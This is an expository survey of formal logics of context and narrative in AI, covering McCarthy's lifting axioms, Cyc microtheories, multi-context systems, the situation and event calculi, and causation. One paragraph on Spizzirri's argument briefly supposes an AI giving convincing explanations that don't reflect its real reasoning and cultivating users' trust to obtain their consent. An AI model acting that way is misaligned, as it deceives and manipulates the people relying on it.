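All the axioms so far have mentioned situations, even those that have nothing to do with change. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, whatever the date. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes on contexts (for CYC)*, compared two ways of writing this for Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. He would have liked to write

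∀x ∀y ∀z [above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)]

but because blocks move, he ordinarily had to put each "above" inside Holds, with a situation s, and begin the formula with ∀s. He admitted that one could live with the longer version if this were the worst case, but there were much more complex ones. His goal, as McCarthy (1986) put it in *Notes on Formalized Contexts*, was to have it both ways. A program reasoning about one scene should be able to write On(Cat, Mat). Elsewhere it should be able to treat this as equivalent to a sentence about John McCarthy's youngest cat, his front door mat and 17:35 on July 12, 1986.

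### Entering and leaving a context

McCarthy's solution was to treat contexts as objects and write ist(c, p) for "p is true in c", as in the Holmes example. The 1986 draft still used Holds(p, c) for this. The two predicates are similar, but the f in Holds(f, s) is a condition such as On(A, B), whereas the p in ist(c, p) can be any sentence, including a general law.

A statement about a context is itself made in some context. In his 1993 notes, McCarthy put this outer context first, followed by a colon, so that

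c0: ist(c, p)

means that ist(c, p) is true in c0. One could then ask in which context that is true, and so on without end. McCarthy considered the regress harmless. At any given time, a program works inside one outermost context, which it doesn't have to mention.

To reason in c, the program *enters* it. If the program has ist(c, p), it can then write p and derive whatever follows, say q. It then *leaves* c and records ist(c, q). This resembles natural deduction, where one assumes p, derives q and concludes p → q. But a context can also include conventions about what words mean, and it may have infinitely many assumptions, only some of them known.

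### From on(A, B, S0) to above(A, B, S0)

McCarthy's central example is a small theory, here called AboveTheory, with two axioms:

∀x ∀y [on(x, y) → above(x, y)]

∀x ∀y ∀z [above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)]

The lower-case "on" and "above" are predicates, so on(x, y) is a sentence, unlike the fluent term On(x, y) in the blocks section. The task is to use this theory in another context, Blocks, where the robot moves things and both predicates take a situation as a third argument.

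The link is a function that gives each situation s a context of its own, Ctx(s), in which people can talk about the blocks as they are in s without mentioning s. *Lifting* means carrying a sentence from one context to another, with whatever rewording the second context needs. McCarthy used three lifting axioms, all stated in Blocks:

∀x ∀y ∀s [on(x, y, s) ↔ ist(Ctx(s), on(x, y))]

∀x ∀y ∀s [above(x, y, s) ↔ ist(Ctx(s), above(x, y))]

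∀p ∀s [ist(AboveTheory, p) → ist(Ctx(s), p)]

Under the first axiom, x is on y in situation s exactly when "x is on y" is true in the context of s. The next axiom does the same for "above". The last axiom makes everything in AboveTheory true in the context of every situation.

Suppose that A is on B in S0. The derivation then runs as follows.

1. c0: ist(Blocks, on(A, B, S0)). This is the starting fact.
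2. Blocks: ist(Ctx(S0), on(A, B)). Enter Blocks and apply the lifting axiom for "on".
3. Ctx(S0): on(A, B). Enter Ctx(S0).
4. Blocks: ist(Ctx(S0), ∀x ∀y [on(x, y) → above(x, y)]). The general lifting axiom brings in the first axiom of AboveTheory.
5. Ctx(S0): ∀x ∀y [on(x, y) → above(x, y)]. Enter Ctx(S0) again.
6. Ctx(S0): above(A, B). This follows from lines 3 and 5.
7. Blocks: ist(Ctx(S0), above(A, B)). Leave Ctx(S0).
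8. Blocks: above(A, B, S0). Apply the lifting axiom for "above" from right to left.
9. c0: ist(Blocks, above(A, B, S0)). Leave Blocks.

McCarthy skipped a step at line 4. He stated in c0 what AboveTheory contains, but the lifting axiom that uses this fact is in Blocks. The derivation therefore also needs the assumption that AboveTheory contains the same sentences when Blocks refers to it. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not hold automatically in every logic of context.

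The robot then moves A to the table, which leads to situation S1. By the successor state axiom from the blocks section, A is no longer on B, so the proof has no starting fact for S1. "Above" needs no effect axiom or frame axiom, because the program derives what is above what from the facts about "on" in each situation.

AboveTheory isn't enough to prove that A is *not* above B in S1, because it gives two ways for one block to be above another but doesn't rule out others. McCarthy (1996), in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, described "above" as the transitive closure of "on", the smallest relation that satisfies both axioms. First-order axioms alone can't restrict "above" to this smallest relation, but circumscribing "above" does.

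Negation also needs care. From ¬on(A, B, S1), the lifting axiom for "on" gives

¬ist(Ctx(S1), on(A, B))

To use the fact that A isn't on B inside the context, however, the program needs

ist(Ctx(S1), ¬on(A, B))

*Context Mereology* (Hayes, 2007) explains why "p is not true in c" and "not-p is true in c" can differ. Hayes mostly has stretches of time in mind and reads ist(c, p) as "p is true throughout c". During a day of travel through Texas and six other American states, neither "I am in Texas" nor "I am not in Texas" was true throughout. Hayes proved from six axioms that a statement is true in a context exactly when it is true at every point inside it. At a single point, "p is not true" and "not-p is true" are equivalent. The context of a snapshot is such a point, so the program may infer either formula from the other if Ctx(S1) is complete in this way. McCarthy's lifting axioms don't guarantee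 that it is.

### What each method costs

The plain alternative is to add a situation argument to every predicate in AboveTheory:

∀x ∀y ∀s [on(x, y, s) → above(x, y, s)]

∀x ∀y ∀z ∀s [above(x, y, s) ∧ above(y, z, s) → above(x, z, s)]

Now above(A, B, S0) follows from on(A, B, S0) in one step of ordinary first-order logic. McCarthy's method needs three extra axioms, a nine-line proof and a logic he had not settled on, so for a theory of only two axioms, using contexts adds more work than it saves.

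Lifting becomes more worthwhile as a theory grows, because adding a situation argument means rewriting every axiom, while lifting takes one axiom for each predicate and a general one for the whole theory. Fifty axioms about "on" and "above" would still need only three lifting axioms. Lifting has the same advantage for other parameters. McCarthy had a function specialize-time(t, c), which yields a context like c but fixed at time t, and he suggested similar relations for places, speakers and hearers. Adding an argument for each of these would mean rewriting all the axioms every time.

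A program could do that rewriting. McCarthy conceded in 1996 that one can always eliminate contexts from a given set of sentences by making the sentences longer. But he objected that no one can refer to the resulting "flat" theory as a whole anymore, so the program can't step outside it and change its assumptions. He called this step *transcending* a context.

AboveTheory, for instance, takes gravity for granted. Suppose the robot's workshop goes into orbit, where some situations are weightless and "above" no longer means much. With contexts, one can restrict the general lifting axiom:

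∀p ∀s [ist(AboveTheory, p) ∧ ¬Holds(Weightless, s) → ist(Ctx(s), p)]

The theory then applies only where things have weight, and its axioms don't change. In the flat version, every axiom has to include that condition. McCarthy's more general proposal was that, by default, sentences carry over between a context and a more specialized one unless something about the case is abnormal.

If a program believes p without qualification, it can infer ist(c0, p), a sentence in a new context outside c0. McCarthy saw that this step alone would be pointless, because the new sentences are just longer versions of the old. The benefit comes when the outer context drops an assumption, which is hard even for people. Long before space travel, for example, Jules Verne imagined that travellers to the moon would lose their weight, but only at a turning point, with the earth's pull felt before it and the moon's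 after. McCarthy left open how a program would know when to transcend its context or which assumption to drop.

### The same words with different meanings

Lifting also deals with a kind of change that situations can't represent. The record of the door contradicted itself until each line had its own situation. McCarthy's example of the other kind is someone who remarks that he is at Stanford University but not at Stanford today. Both halves are about the same day, so a situation argument doesn't help:

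at(jmc, Stanford, S)

¬at(jmc, Stanford, S)

"At" means regularly working at a place in the first half of the remark and being physically there in the second. With c1 for a context that uses the first sense and c2 for one that uses the second, the record becomes

ist(c1, at(jmc, Stanford))

ist(c2, ¬at(jmc, Stanford))

When a reader goes from c1 to c2, nothing happens to McCarthy or the university and every fluent keeps its value, but the same string of symbols goes from true to false. The definition of material change doesn't cover this case, because it is about whether one statement, with its meaning held fixed, is true in each of two situations.

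To use both facts together, one lifts them into a context with a separate word for each sense, such as WorksAt and PresentAt:

ist(c1, at(x, y)) ↔ WorksAt(x, y)

ist(c2, at(x, y)) ↔ PresentAt(x, y)

McCarthy called this *relative decontextualization*. The philosopher W. V. Quine had written of "eternal sentences", whose truth doesn't depend on context, but McCarthy doubted that any language could express them. He settled for a context above every context that occurs in a given discussion, though someone may have to transcend that context too.

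The name "Holmes" refers to a different man in each of the two contexts. McCarthy used value(c, t) for the value of a term t in context c. The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and 1 in the context of American legal history. His mother's maiden name is Jackson in the legal context, and would be even if no one today knew it, but the term has no value in the stories. The range of possible values can also vary, since the justice's wife was a real woman and any wife of the detective would be fictitious. This is a problem for value but not for ist, because a sentence is true or false in either context, while a term may have values of different kinds. McCarthy thought that many applications could ignore this and use one fixed domain.

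McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, note that a narrower context may be more specific in terminology, as well as in time and place. In their database example, the US Air Force and General Electric both record prices for the jet engines General Electric sells it, but with different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. This difference matters when a program has to check whether the Air Force's prices are up to date.

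Suppose General Electric lists an engine at $5 million without spare parts, and the Air Force lists it at $6 million, including $1 million for spares. A program that compares the two numbers reports an error, although both are correct. If General Electric then raises its price to $6 million, the numbers match, and the program wrongly reports that the Air Force's record is up to date. McCarthy adds a third context, whose language can state what each price includes, and lifting rules that translate both databases into it. In that context, the databases disagree only after the price changes.

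Lifting can even connect contexts with no words in common. In another of McCarthy's examples, the only thing one can state in the context of a wire in a microwave oven is whether its signal is 0 or 1. Under a lifting axiom, "the signal is 0" is true in the context of the wire at time t if and only if "the door is open at t" is true in the context of the whole oven.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that words for values shift in this way for AI systems, partly because of what the systems themselves do. Developers fix a value in a reward model or a list of principles, and widespread use of the system then changes what the word for it covers. "Transparency" may at first mean giving clear explanations. Once a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the word could mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original encoding doesn't specify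 which. "Consent" becomes ambiguous in a similar way when users approve actions only because the system has cultivated their trust. Spizzirri calls this the *extended frame problem* and argues that retraining on new preferences doesn't solve it, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. Spizzirri considers continual updating an improvement, but one that only replaces one fixed target with another each round. The examples illustrate the argument but don't test it. "Transparency" may instead have been ambiguous from the start, like "at Stanford", since people could tell a convincing explanation from a true one long before AI. In that case, the developers may just have failed to say which sense they meant.

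Linguists also use the term *situational context* for the circumstances in which somebody speaks, such as the place, the people present and what they are doing. When a surgeon says "Scalpel" during an operation, the circumstances make this a request for a number 3 scalpel. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) includes something similar, down to the lighting and the noise, among seven kinds of context that speakers share. Situational context has a different role from a situation in McCarthy's sense, though the two are easy to confuse because both may be the same operating room at the same moment. If a nurse says that the scalpel is ready, the situational context determines which scalpel she means, and whether that scalpel is ready depends on the situation.

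One theory may not be able to cover all of this. Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, objected to treating context as an undefined notion that can be formalized in the same way for many different tasks. He thought that any theory of context in natural language has to account for the special nature of language. A year earlier, McCarthy had rejected the demand for a definition, comparing the question of what a context is to that of what a group element is. The integers form a group under addition, and many other things form groups too, because they all obey the group axioms. The comparison supports studying contexts through axioms. However, mathematicians agree on the axioms for groups, while researchers have proposed several logics of context that differ in what they can express.

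### A derivation in search of a logic

McCarthy wrote that he was more attached to his derivation than to any logical system and would prefer whichever system preserved it with the least change. He knew of several candidates but thought all of them had disadvantages. The difficulties come from three places in the derivation.

Michael Genesereth pointed out that the general lifting axiom *quantifies into* ist, meaning that a quantifier outside ist governs a variable inside it. The axioms for "on" and "above" do the same with x and y. If the second argument of ist is a quoted sentence, then "on(x, y)" is only a string of characters that includes the letter x, so a quantifier outside the quotation marks can't make that letter stand for block A.

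Line 4 puts a sentence in place of the variable p. In first-order logic, a variable stands for an object, so only a name may replace it. Line 5 then asserts the same expression, which therefore has to work as a name in line 4 and as a sentence in line 5.

The third difficulty is that ist(c0, ist(Blocks, p)) puts one predicate inside another. As with fluents, the remedy is to turn the inner predicate into a function, which gives ist(c0, Ist(Blocks, p)). McCarthy put this off. A careless repair can produce a version of the liar paradox, because it can let the language name its own sentences and freely assert that they are true. The logicians Attardi and Simi argued that lifting rules lead to such paradoxes unless one restricts where the rules may appear.

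### Microtheories in Cyc

R. V. Guha, who built the context mechanism for Cyc, developed his version in a 1991 Stanford thesis that both influenced and drew on McCarthy's notes. He divided the database into *microtheories*, such as AboveTheory, each with its own axioms and vocabulary. Guha extended first-order logic to include contexts and treated most lifting as a default. Words keep their meaning from one context to another unless a rule changes it, and a rule for one word applies to every sentence that contains it. If tall(x) in one context becomes tall(x, Person) in another, the program can translate "A and B are tall" without a separate rule.

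By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and it had become hard to fit each new one into a single flat world. According to Lenat, who led the project, its builders sorted the rules into hundreds of contexts, but the scheme proved inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that they allowed only trivial cases. This left little reason to write down each context's assumptions, so hardly anyone did. People also found it hard to decide which context a new fact belonged in.

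Lenat describes a failure that can arise in problems with the same structure as McCarthy's derivation. Someone asserts P → Q in one context and P in another, then asks about Q in a third. The program can't answer if either assertion fails to reach the third context. In the blocks example, AboveTheory contains the law that whatever is on a thing is above it, Ctx(S0) contains "A is on B", and the question is asked in Blocks. McCarthy's nine-line derivation moves facts between these contexts as needed, but someone must first write all the lifting axioms, and the program must find the right ones.

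Lenat proposed replacing unanalysed contexts with regions in a space of twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. A situation's time is one of the twelve coordinates. Each assertion is true in some region, and a program can compare regions instead of searching for lifting rules. He expected lifting to take much less computation this way.

### Logics with ist as an operator

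Buvac and Mason (1993), in *Propositional Logic of Context*, made ist a modality, an operator that applies to a sentence as "not" does. Sentences no longer need names, so nesting causes no problems. They also left out quantifiers, which avoids the other two difficulties. These choices let them show that their proof system is sound and complete, meaning it proves exactly the valid formulas.

Bouquet and Serafini (2003), in *On the difference between bridge rules and lifting axioms*, set out how the logic works. A context corresponds to a set of truth assignments, each giving one way things might be there. The formula ist(c, p) is true if p is true in every assignment in the set. One of the axioms is

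ist(c, p → q) → [ist(c, p) → ist(c, q)]

With this, line 7 of McCarthy's derivation follows from lines 2 and 4 without entering Ctx(S0), but someone must first write the law for A and B specifically.

The drawback is that AboveTheory must be written out for particular blocks. Three blocks form nine ordered pairs and 27 ordered triples if repeats are allowed, so the theory's two axioms become 36 sentences. Each situation then needs 18 lifting axioms for "on" and "above" and another 36 to bring in the theory, and on the history view there are infinitely many situations.

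In this logic, the contents of a context can also depend on the context from which one views it. McCarthy's skipped step at line 4 is therefore not valid without a separate assumption that AboveTheory has the same contents viewed from Blocks as from c0.

Buvac and Mason gave each context its own vocabulary, which seems to suit the detective whose mother has no maiden name. But Bouquet and Serafini report that a formula is valid exactly when it is true in all models where every context has the full vocabulary, so the separate vocabularies don't affect which formulas are valid.

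*Quantificational Logic of Context* restores the quantifiers. Contexts become objects that variables can range over, and any formula of predicate logic can stand inside ist. This suits the lifting axioms for "on" and "above", with their variables for blocks and situations. The general axiom ∀p remains a problem if no variable ranges over sentences. For AboveTheory, one can do without it by lifting its two axioms separately:

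∀s ist(Ctx(s), ∀x ∀y [on(x, y) → above(x, y)])

∀s ist(Ctx(s), ∀x ∀y ∀z [above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)])

The derivation then succeeds, but whoever adds an axiom to AboveTheory must also add a line here. Because the logic includes predicate logic, no program can decide in every case whether a formula is valid.

### Two views of a magic box

All these approaches state the relation between two contexts in an outer context. *What is Local Models Semantics?* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia 2002) uses no outer context. Each context has its own language and its own models, and a *compatibility relation* specifies which models can occur together.

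In their example, Mr. Blue and Mr. Pink look at a glass box from different sides. The box has six sectors and contains exactly two balls. Neither man can judge depth, so two balls in line look like one. Mr. Blue can see a ball on the left or the right. Mr. Pink can see one on the left, in the centre or on the right. A ball on Mr. Blue's right need not be on Mr. Pink's right, and "in the centre" has no meaning for Mr. Blue.

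The compatibility relation follows from the number of balls. If either man sees only one ball, the other must see two, which leaves twelve possible pairs of views. Suppose Mr. Blue sees a ball on the left and none on the right, and Mr. Pink sees none in the centre.

1. Three of the twelve pairs fit what Mr. Blue sees. In them, Mr. Pink sees balls on the left and in the centre, on the left and right, or in the centre and on the right.
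2. Only one of these has no ball in the centre.
3. Mr. Pink therefore sees a ball on the left and another on the right.

The reasoning never uses a description of the box from a neutral standpoint, or a common meaning for "left".

In the matching proof systems, called *multi-context systems*, contexts are linked by *bridge rules*, such as "from p in context 1, infer q in context 2". Bouquet and Serafini point out that the external context required by lifting axioms essentially duplicates the information in all the others, which is costly when there are many. They also proved that lifting axioms can't always replace bridge rules. Their counterexample has two rules:

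- From p in context 1, infer q in context 2.
- From q in context 2, infer r in context 1.

Assume p in context 1. The first rule gives q in context 2, and the second gives r back in context 1. Discharging the assumption proves p → r in context 1. The obvious lifting axioms are ist(1, p) → ist(2, q) and ist(2, q) → ist(1, r), and together they yield only

ist(1, p) → ist(1, r)

This formula is weaker than ist(1, p → r). Suppose context 1 leaves open whether p is true. Then ist(1, p) is false, so the formula is true regardless of r. But context 1 may allow a case where p is true and r is false, and then p → r is not true throughout the context. Bouquet and Serafini showed that no other choice of lifting axioms would work either. More general formulas with ist can work, at least when there are finitely many contexts with finite languages.

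Serafini (2004), in *Comparing Formal theories of Context in AI*, concluded that the multi-context approach is more adequate than Buvac and Mason's logic, because many applications need contexts to be more independent than that logic allows. Although Serafini had helped develop multi-context systems, the magic box example and databases that belong to different organizations support his conclusion.

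McCarthy's blocks, by contrast, would need separate bridge rules for each situation, or a pattern that generates them, because Ghidini and Giunchiglia use only propositional languages, in which one can't write ∀s. Some context must also have words for both situations in a statement such as "A was above B in S0 but isn't in S1". For the blocks, the outer context that Bouquet and Serafini consider a drawback is where one compares the situations before and after a move.

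## What actually happened on Junior's journey

The basic situation calculus can express where a flight would take somebody, but not that anybody boarded it. Its standard task is *projection*, which means working out what would be true if somebody performed a given sequence of actions. For instance, in *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) have a robot pick up A and B, drop B, repair it and then drop A, and they conclude that B would not be broken. They also note that the language can't express when an action takes place, how long it lasts or that two actions happen at once. A story about two people on different continents needs most of what the language can't express.

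### Two stories side by side

McCarthy (2001) wrote such a story as a *narrative*, a set of statements about which events happened and what held at various points. Junior flies from Glasgow to Moscow by way of London:

Holds(At(Junior, Glasgow), S0)

Occurs(Does(Junior, Fly(Glasgow, London)), S0)

S0 < S1

Holds(At(Junior, London), S1)

Occurs(Does(Junior, Fly(London, Moscow)), S1)

S1 < S2

Holds(At(Junior, Moscow), S2)

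The sign < means "is earlier than". In further sentences, Junior has a ticket for each flight, Ticket1 and Ticket2. By default, he still has Ticket2 in London. He also still has Ticket1, unless somebody adds that taking a flight uses up its ticket.

Meanwhile, Daddy stacks blocks in New York. In S0′ he has three blocks, with Block3 on Block1. He moves Block3 to the table, then Block2 onto Block1, then Block3 onto Block2, which takes him through S1′ and S2′ to S3′.

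Combining the stories means putting their two lists of sentences together. No sentence relates Junior's situations to Daddy's, so if no two of the seven situations coincide, the combined narrative allows all 35 possible orders. McCarthy took real situations to have a single order in time, but he thought a narrator needs to state it only where the stories affect each other. He later gave the example of Louis Pasteur's election to the French Academy of Sciences in 1862, during the American Civil War. Historians don't mention either event in connection with the other.

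In *Combining Narratives* (1998), McCarthy and Costello say that a major benefit of their version of the calculus is that two narratives that don't interact can be joined consistently. In his 2002 paper, McCarthy added that the joint theory is a *conservative extension* of each. It proves exactly what Junior's story proves about Junior alone, and exactly what Daddy's story proves about Daddy alone. Proving more requires adding a sentence that links the two stories. For example, if S0′ comes between S0 and S1, then Junior still has his tickets when Daddy starts on the blocks.

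McCarthy handled concurrent events by not forbidding them. The narrative puts Junior in London in some situation after S0 but doesn't identify that situation with the result of the flight in S0, so Daddy can move a block while Junior is in the air. The axiom that ties Occurs to Next, used in the buzzer and stuffy room examples, is stricter. McCarthy remarked in 2001 that asserting S0 = S0′ would do no harm to either story, but with the Next axiom and ordinary frame axioms it would cause a contradiction. Next(S0) would be both the result of the flight, where Block3 is still on Block1, and the result of Daddy's first move, where Block3 is on the table. McCarthy hoped to combine the two treatments in later work.

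A narrator may also report facts that nothing earlier implies, such as that it was raining when Benjamin Franklin arrived in London. McCarthy therefore considered narrative easier than planning, which requires guaranteeing the effects of each action. He thought prediction was harder still, because it requires inferring people's actions from their motives. But some narratives are anomalous. If Junior flies to Moscow and the next sentence puts him in Peking, a reader feels something is missing. McCarthy wanted to define a proper narrative but wasn't sure how. He suggested using a counterpart of the word "but" to mark facts that don't follow from earlier events.

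### The lost ticket

In the second version, something goes wrong in London:

Occurs(Loses(Junior, Ticket2), S1)

McCarthy left out Does because losing a ticket happens to Junior, and laws about voluntary actions shouldn't apply to it. Junior can't afford another ticket, so he telegraphs Daddy for the fare. Daddy, who normally indulges him, doesn't have the money either. He sells Block3 and sends the fare, and Junior buys Ticket3 and flies to Moscow. The two stories now have to fit together in time:

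S2 < S3′ < S4′ < S3

Junior sends the telegram in S2. Daddy receives it and sells the block in S3′, and he sends the money in S4′. Junior buys the new ticket in S3. The order of Daddy's earlier moves relative to the first flight and the loss is still open.

| Conclusion | Original stories | Junior loses Ticket2 | Daddy also sells Block3 and sends the fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior reaches London | follows | follows | follows |
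| The two flights are enough to get Junior to Moscow | follows | no longer follows | no longer follows; he must also buy Ticket3 |
| Daddy still has three blocks at the end | follows | follows | false |
| Block2 ends up on Block1 | follows | follows | follows |

The loss of the ticket matters to the proof that Junior reaches Moscow, because one of its premises is that he has a ticket for the second flight. It doesn't matter to any proof about the blocks. Only the sentences about the telegram and the sale connect the loss to events in New York.

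Adding one sentence has this effect only if Junior's arrival is inferred rather than stated. McCarthy took the story from a 1992 manuscript about an unexpected obstacle to a plan, where the arrival was inferred. The first narrative above, however, states that Junior boarded the second flight and was in Moscow afterwards. Adding the loss of the ticket withdraws neither statement, so Junior loses his ticket and somehow still gets to Moscow. McCarthy noticed this and asked in his working notes, "What is the semantics of 'somehow'?" For the second narrative, he replaced the sentences about the second flight and changed S2 from a situation in Moscow to one in London.

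The default that no other events took place can also exclude too much. If a narrative includes only somebody's purchase of a box of Kleenex, one shouldn't conclude that the buyer never took it off the shelf or paid the clerk. McCarthy wanted to treat narratives as objects, with Elaborates(N2, N1) meaning that N2 is a more detailed version of N1. Every statement would then take its narrative as an extra argument, as in Occurs(e, s, N), and a program could drop the argument by entering a context for N. This would also distinguish the two uses of S2. McCarthy offered the proposal only as a start and gave no axioms for Elaborates.

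### One path through the tree

Javier Pinto and Ray Reiter had another way to state what happened. On the history reading, situations form a tree that branches wherever different actions are possible, and the world follows only one path through it. Pinto and Reiter mark the situations on that path with a predicate, Actual:

Actual(S0)

Actual(Result(a, s)) → Actual(s) ∧ Poss(a, s)

Actual(Result(a, s)) ∧ Actual(Result(a′, s)) → a = a′

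Occurs(a, s) ↔ Actual(Result(a, s))

The path starts at S0. A later situation is on the path only if the previous situation is on it and the action between them was possible. The path never forks, and an action occurs in s exactly when the situation it leads to is on the path.

Suppose Junior is in London in S1 with Ticket2 in his pocket. On one branch from S1 he loses the ticket, and on another he flies to Moscow. If he loses the ticket, only the first resulting situation is actual, but the one in which he is in Moscow is still in the tree. The theory therefore represents both what happened and what would have happened if he had boarded at once. Daddy's moves have to go on the same path as Junior's actions. The two flights and three moves in the original stories can be interleaved in ten ways, and the theory can leave open which one is actual.

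Reiter added clock times by giving each action a time, as *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* describes, and having the situation after an action start at that action's time. One can then say that Junior's plane left at noon by stating that a departure action with that time is on the actual path.

General rules about occurrences are harder to state. One example is the occurrence axiom that the air gets stuffy in every situation where both vents are blocked and the room is still fresh. Somebody could block vent 1 first or vent 2 first, and the tree contains both histories. The axiom makes Getstuffy occur at the end of each, so both histories are actual by the definition of Occurs, and the actual path forks. Adding Actual(s) to the axiom's condition prevents this, but the axiom then covers only what does happen, not what would happen if somebody blocked the vents.

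In *Occurrences and narratives as constraints in the branching structure*, Pinto (1998) therefore let statements about occurrences constrain the branches of the tree. One of his examples is a person who will call the police if he is at home when a neighbour's burglar alarm goes off. This should be true even if the alarm never goes off. Another is a train to Ottawa that leaves every day at 7 pm unless something unusual prevents it.

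McCarthy counted five occurrence predicates in Pinto's system. The train example uses one that relates an action to a time, which is enough to represent a timetable. The alarm example uses another, which has an extra argument for a second action, such as the alarm that prompts the call. The sunrise at 6:03 differs from both because nobody can prevent it.

### McCarthy's single predicate

McCarthy thought one predicate was enough, because the differences can go into the conditions of the occurrence axioms. His axiom for the train is

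Value(Time, s) = 7pm ∧ ¬Prevented(TrainLeaves, s) → Occurs(TrainLeaves, s)

For the sunrise, one leaves out the middle clause. McCarthy gave no axiom for the neighbour's alarm, but his vocabulary allows one:

Occurs(AlarmSounds, s) ∧ Holds(Home, s) → Occurs(CallPolice, Next(s))

To make an event depend on something long past, one can record the past event in a fluent. For Pinto's example "If you eat the forbidden fruit you will be expelled", McCarthy used a fluent HasOccurred(e) that becomes true when e occurs and stays true from then on. An axiom then makes God expel the eater in any situation where HasOccurred is true of the eating. As written, the axiom makes God expel the eater again in every later situation, so it needs the further condition that he hasn't done so yet.

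These axioms are simpler than Pinto's because they have no time parameters. In McCarthy's formalism, situations and events have no duration, and he proposed treating the passage of clock time, when it matters, as a separate process that runs alongside the others. But the train axiom applies only if the clock reads exactly 7 in some situation. If a story goes directly from a situation at 6:50 to one at 7:10, the axiom never applies and nothing makes the train leave. A clock that ticks every minute supplies the missing situation, but then a tick and the departure both occur in it. As with the lamp and the relay, there must be a single next situation that has the effects of both events.

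Another of Pinto's examples is a house alarm that goes off unless somebody disconnects it within 60 seconds of the door opening. With McCarthy's predicate, one needs an extra fluent to record when the door opened. McCarthy's approach can handle examples about timing, but only by using fluents to replace the time parameters he removed from Occurs.

### The same story on a time line

The event calculus puts time first. Kowalski and Sergot introduced it in 1986 as a way to program databases that keep track of events. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a version in first-order logic that has time points instead of situations, and treats them as real numbers. Happens(e, t) means that event e happens at time t, and HoldsAt(f, t) means that fluent f holds then. Initiates(e, f, t) and Terminates(e, f, t) mean that e at time t makes f start or stop holding. The simplest version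 has three axioms:

Initially(f) ∧ ¬Clipped(0, f, t) → HoldsAt(f, t)

Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → HoldsAt(f, t₂)

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃e ∃t [Happens(e, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)]

A fluent holds if it held at the start or some event initiated it, and no event has terminated it since.

Suppose Junior has Ticket2 from the start, flies to London on Flight1 at 9:00 and takes Flight2 at 15:00. We treat both flights as instantaneous. Flight1 initiates InLondon. Flight2 initiates InMoscow and terminates InLondon, provided that Junior is in London and has Ticket2 at the time. The following proof shows that he is in Moscow at 20:00.

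1. ¬Clipped(0, HasTicket2, 15). Nothing has happened that would take the ticket from him.
2. HoldsAt(HasTicket2, 15), by the first axiom.
3. HoldsAt(InLondon, 15), by the second axiom, because of Flight1.
4. Initiates(Flight2, InMoscow, 15), from lines 2 and 3.
5. HoldsAt(InMoscow, 20), by the second axiom again.

If we add Happens(LoseTicket2, 12), where losing the ticket terminates HasTicket2, line 1 becomes false and the proof fails from line 2 on. The simple axioms can prove only that fluents hold. Shanahan's full version has matching axioms for proving that they don't, and with those we can prove that Junior isn't in Moscow at 20:00, given that he wasn't there at the start.

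Line 1 depends on two assumptions, that events have no unexpected effects and that there are no unexpected events. "Nothing else changed" combined them in the case of the missing car, but Shanahan makes them separately. For the first, he circumscribes Initiates and Terminates in the part of the theory about effects. For the second, he circumscribes Happens in the part that describes the story. This separation avoids the case where the gun unloads itself.

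Durations are easy to express here. Junior is without a ticket for the second flight for three hours, from 12:00 until that flight leaves at 15:00, whereas McCarthy's narrative gives only the order of events. In the full version, an event can also have a start and an end, as a flight should. Two events can happen at the same time without conflict, because no axiom requires a unique next situation. Daddy's moves can have their own times, and one can leave their order relative to Junior's flights unstated, as McCarthy does.

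However, the line leaves out events that didn't happen. To find out whether Junior would have reached Moscow if he hadn't lost his ticket, one has to delete the loss from the story and start the proof again, while the tree contains both branches. McCarthy gave an example that needs both the line and the tree. A traveller to Scotland takes the low road if it would get him there at least as soon as the high road, and otherwise takes the high road. The conclusion states that one of the two actions occurs, but the condition compares the results of both, and a single time line has no term for the arrival by the road he doesn't take.

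Planning differs for the same reason. In his statement for the *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, Reiter pointed out that planning in the situation calculus uses deduction, whereas linear-time approaches such as the event calculus need abduction. In the tree, a plan for reaching Moscow is a situation, and one can prove that a situation exists in which Junior is in Moscow. On a time line, one has to look for a set of Happens statements that would put him there if they were assumed.

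Rob Miller and Murray Shanahan combined the two by adding a time line to the situation calculus. Their function State(t) gives the situation that results from performing, in order, all the actions that happened before t. Holds(f, State(t)) can then replace HoldsAt(f, t), and one can still apply Result to State(t) to find what some other action would have led to.

### Which events got Junior to Moscow

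Batusov and Soutchanski use the backward method from the blocks section to find which actions in a history made a statement true. The method first finds the action that made the statement true and after which it stayed true. It then does the same for the condition that this action needed, and so on back to S0. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* restates this method.

In a shortened history of the second narrative, Junior flies to London, loses Ticket2, receives money, buys Ticket3 and flies to Moscow. Suppose he can buy Ticket3 only in London and only with the money, which can reach him at any time.

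| Statement or condition | Event that made it true for good |
|---|---|
| Junior is in Moscow | flying to Moscow |
| He is in London with a ticket to Moscow | buying Ticket3 |
| He is in London with enough money | receiving the money |
| He is in London | flying to London |
| He is in Glasgow with Ticket1 | none; true in S0 |

The condition in the second row was already true when Junior landed, but the loss made it false again, so the purchase is one of the causes of his being in Moscow. Every other event except the loss is also a cause.

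Suppose instead that Daddy sends money only if Junior has no ticket. Junior must then be in London without Ticket2 before he receives the money. Losing the ticket made this true, so the loss is now a cause of his reaching Moscow. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* has a similar result about a power plant where the cooling system fails, engineers repair it and it fails again. The repair counts as a cause of the system's being broken at the end, because an already broken system can't fail.

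The loss fails the usual *but-for* test, because without it Junior would have used Ticket2 and reached Moscow anyway. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* reports a proof that the causes found by working backwards are sufficient for the effect but may be unnecessary, since other events in the history might have produced it without them.

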